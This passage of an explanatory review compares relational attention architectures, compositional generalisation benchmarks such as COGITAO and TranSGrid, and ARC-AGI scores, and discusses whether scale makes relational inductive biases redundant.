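where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 16 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 16 tokens. Altabaa and Lafferty trained three pairs of models on 10 billion tokens of educational web text.

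| Weights, transformer | Weights, DAT | Perplexity, transformer | Perplexity, DAT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 353 million | 343 million | 16.94 | 16.09 | 5.0% |
| 757 million | 734 million | 14.65 | 14.31 | 2.3% |
| 1.31 billion | 1.27 billion | 13.63 | 13.43 | 1.5% |

The DAT was better at every size with slightly fewer weights, but its advantage fell by more than two thirds from the smallest pair of models to the largest. Three sizes are a weak basis for predicting that the advantage would disappear in models hundreds of times larger. All the models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the largest had only about eight tokens per weight, while the smallest had 28.

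The researchers examined what the relational heads of the 343-million-weight DAT had learned. In one first-layer relation, the word "model" scored highly with "state", "machine" and "mathematical". The relations tended to link words with related meanings, whereas ordinary attention heads often follow position, syntax or punctuation. A few chosen examples don't establish what the network uses these relations for, and relatedness in meaning is looser than an abstract relation such as "same".

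### Learning from ten million words

If a relational bias helps mainly by saving data, the benefit should be easiest to see when text is scarce. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, trained DATs for the BabyLM challenge, which limits training to 10 or 100 million words. Their main measure was BLiMP, a test made of pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

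Trained on 10 million words, the best DAT scored 70.66 per cent and the best standard transformer 68.16. The gains were largest on structural matters such as subject-verb agreement, where one would expect a relational module to help, and smaller on word meanings. But the two designs also differed in their activation functions and weight initialisation, so relational attention may not account for all of the 2.5-point difference.

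Among models with 12 heads, average grammar accuracy peaked at 70.33 per cent with six relational and six ordinary heads, but overall it fell as the relational share rose. Each extra relational head replaced an ordinary one, so the models evidently needed both.

Brasoveanu and colleagues also found that the Abstractor's simpler attention worked as well as the DAT's at this scale. In Altabaa and Lafferty's own language models, the simpler attention had been no better than a standard transformer. With 100 million words of training text, the DAT's version scored higher on six of seven tests, but the comparison used only one model of each kind. The study had no matched standard transformer trained on that much text, so it doesn't show whether the advantage over ordinary attention lasts as the text grows.

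### New combinations of familiar steps

COGITAO, the set of grid tasks described earlier, controls how many steps a problem takes and which combinations are new, which grammar tests and perplexity do not. The small transformers tested on it did poorly on sequences longer than those in training, and Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report even worse results on new pairs of familiar transformations. The looped transformer produced the right grid for 81.0 per cent of familiar problems but only 0.1 per cent of problems with new pairs, and the other three networks solved none of the new-pair problems. The new pairs were no longer than the sequences in training, so length did not cause these failures. The networks often applied a transformation from training instead of the one requested.

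The researchers then gave similar tasks to five large language models. Each prompt contained five worked examples and one new grid. In one version the transformations had descriptive names, such as "translate_up", and in the other they had codes, such as "t1", whose meaning the model had to infer. The table shows how many of the 50 grids (49 in one case) the two best models got exactly right.

| Problem | Gemini 3 Pro, named | Gemini 3 Pro, coded | o3, named | o3, coded |
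|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pair, after single steps and pairs | 39 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Familiar pair, after pairs only | 35 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| New pair, after single steps and pairs | 14 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| New pair, after pairs only | 11 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Longer sequence, after single steps and pairs | 24 | 15 | 6 | 13 |

Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not solve the problem, and the drop from 39 to 14 supports them. But the same results also favour general models, since Gemini 3 Pro solved 28 per cent of new pairs after five examples, whereas networks trained on 100,000 examples solved almost none. Each count comes from at most 50 prompts with one attempt each, so Gemini's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 42 per cent. The models also date from 2025.

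The paper also reports that nearly all the models did significantly better with descriptive names. This is wrong for o3, which did better with codes in four of the five rows.

### When the steps have to be found

COGITAO's tasks specify which transformations a network must apply. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that naming the steps removes much of the difficulty. In their test, TranSGrid, a network receives two 6 by 6 boards of digits and must find a series of actions that turns the first into the second. It can use ten kinds of action, such as shifting a row or rotating a block of four cells, and any series that works counts as correct.

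Actions can largely cancel one another. Shifting a row left and a column up, then the row back right and the column back down, moves only three cells from where they started. Someone who sees only the boards before and after would hardly guess that there were four actions. Qi and colleagues defined 12 combinations of this kind, each three to five actions long, and included up to three of them in each puzzle.

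The researchers trained seven ordinary transformers on 30 million puzzles with solutions of one to nine actions. The "random" column gives results on new puzzles made from random actions. The other columns cover the 4,800 TranSGrid puzzles, for which they controlled the number of combinations. All figures are percentages of puzzles solved.

| Weights (millions) | Random | TranSGrid | 1–4 actions | 5–8 actions | 9–12 actions |
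|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 25.8 | 16.1 | 46.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.89 | 35.8 | 18.1 | 48.9 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 7.45 | 61.9 | 26.8 | 64.6 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| 11.13 | 71.3 | 32.1 | 71.1 | 19.7 | 5.4 |
| 44.29 | 73.9 | 37.7 | 78.1 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| 59.00 | 78.3 | 50.4 | 92.1 | 45.0 | 14.1 |
| 88.43 | 79.6 | 55.3 | 95.9 | 54.3 | 15.8 |

Success fell sharply in all seven models as the number of combinations rose. Every model solved fewer than 40 per cent of the puzzles with two combinations, although only 10.8 per cent of those puzzles were longer than any in training. The effect of combinations is not fully separate from that of length, because two combinations take at least six actions, so puzzles with more combinations also tend to be longer.

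To address that objection, Qi and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they kept the lengths the same but made the actions in puzzles of up to nine steps affect separate parts of the board. The largest model's score rose from 55.3 to 78.4 per cent, close to its score on random puzzles. The interaction between steps was therefore a major source of difficulty, separate from the number of steps.

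In a third version, the model received every action except the last. Qi and colleagues write that this too restored performance to roughly the level of the random puzzles. But with a single answer per puzzle, the largest model solved only 65.3 per cent. It came close to that level, at 78.4 per cent, only when the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any of eight answers was right.

Size clearly helped on TranSGrid, and the largest of the seven models is tiny compared with a modern language model. None of them had relational heads or a loop. They also output only actions, so they had to track each intermediate board internally.

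### ARC puzzles in late 2026

The leading general models have improved fastest on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzle tests run by the ARC Prize Foundation. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains that the third version, unlike the first two, is interactive and requires an agent to adapt to unfamiliar environments.

On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24.03 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 per cent in December 2026.

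OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. The standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, lets the model carry forward notes that it selects (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With OpenAI's own harness, the same model scored 99.9 per cent (Constantin, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first to reach 100 per cent (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026), again with a special harness.

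The harness alone accounts for a difference of 37 points, so these scores describe a model together with the software around it. Both that software and the game contribute repetition. The game updates after each move, as in Box-World, and the notes preserve what the model has worked out so far.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that, in its notes, Astra builds a compact symbolic model of each environment, including the lengths of mechanisms and the controls that operate them. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, takes this as vindication, but cautions that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or much about how the system works. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether Astra's architecture contains any special relational structure.

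### Written reasoning as repetition

A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the same network again for every token:

wₜ₊₁ = F( x, w₁, …, wₜ )

where x is the problem, w₁ to wₜ are the tokens written so far and F is the whole network, including the choice of the next token. Each result becomes part of the next input, for as many steps as the model keeps writing. This fits the definition of a compositional mechanism.

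In the room with two loose keys, for example, a model can write down which box the blue key opens and which key is inside, then start its next sentence from that key. Each sentence requires matching one key to one lock. Words are also discrete, which keeps small errors from building up, as discrete states did in a looped network.

Ke, Hsu and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Explain Before You Answer*, a review of more than 100 studies of visual reasoning. Some models go directly from an image and a question to an answer. Others first produce intermediate steps, which may be sentences, symbolic operations or calls to an external tool. Ke and colleagues conclude that when a task takes several steps, direct models gain less than proportionally from extra data and computing power.

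Models that reason in writing have a mechanism for composition, so their success does not show that composition is unnecessary. The mechanism does not guarantee success either. The transformer that wrote out its arithmetic in an earlier experiment soon failed beyond the sizes it had trained on. DeepSeek-R1T2 also writes out its reasoning, but it solved none of the new pairs in the COGITAO tests.

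### Has scale made the bias redundant?

Large general-purpose models arguably no longer need a relational bias. A relational module mainly reduces the amount of data a model needs, and general models have plenty. Even Altabaa and colleagues, who designed the Abstractor, accept that a transformer can learn relational tasks given enough examples, and that large language models complete some analogies after training on vast amounts of text. The shrinking gain in perplexity fits this view. The DAT also runs more slowly than a standard transformer, for which programmers have written highly optimised code.

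General models already have a relational bias, because self-attention compares every pair of entities with shared weights. The argument that scale makes relational biases redundant is therefore sound only for extra modules, which add a second, stricter bias that large models may not need.

Perplexity may also understate what the stricter bias contributes, because it averages over every token, and most tokens in ordinary text probably don't depend on an abstract relation between distant words. A module that helped a great deal with the few that do would barely change the average. The BabyLM results are weak evidence for this, because the gains were concentrated in particular kinds of grammar. Altabaa and Lafferty compared their language models only on perplexity, and their largest pair had about 1.3 billion weights. A better experiment would test larger matched models, with and without relational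 heads, on problems like those in COGITAO and TranSGrid, and would let the models write out their reasoning in only half of the trials.
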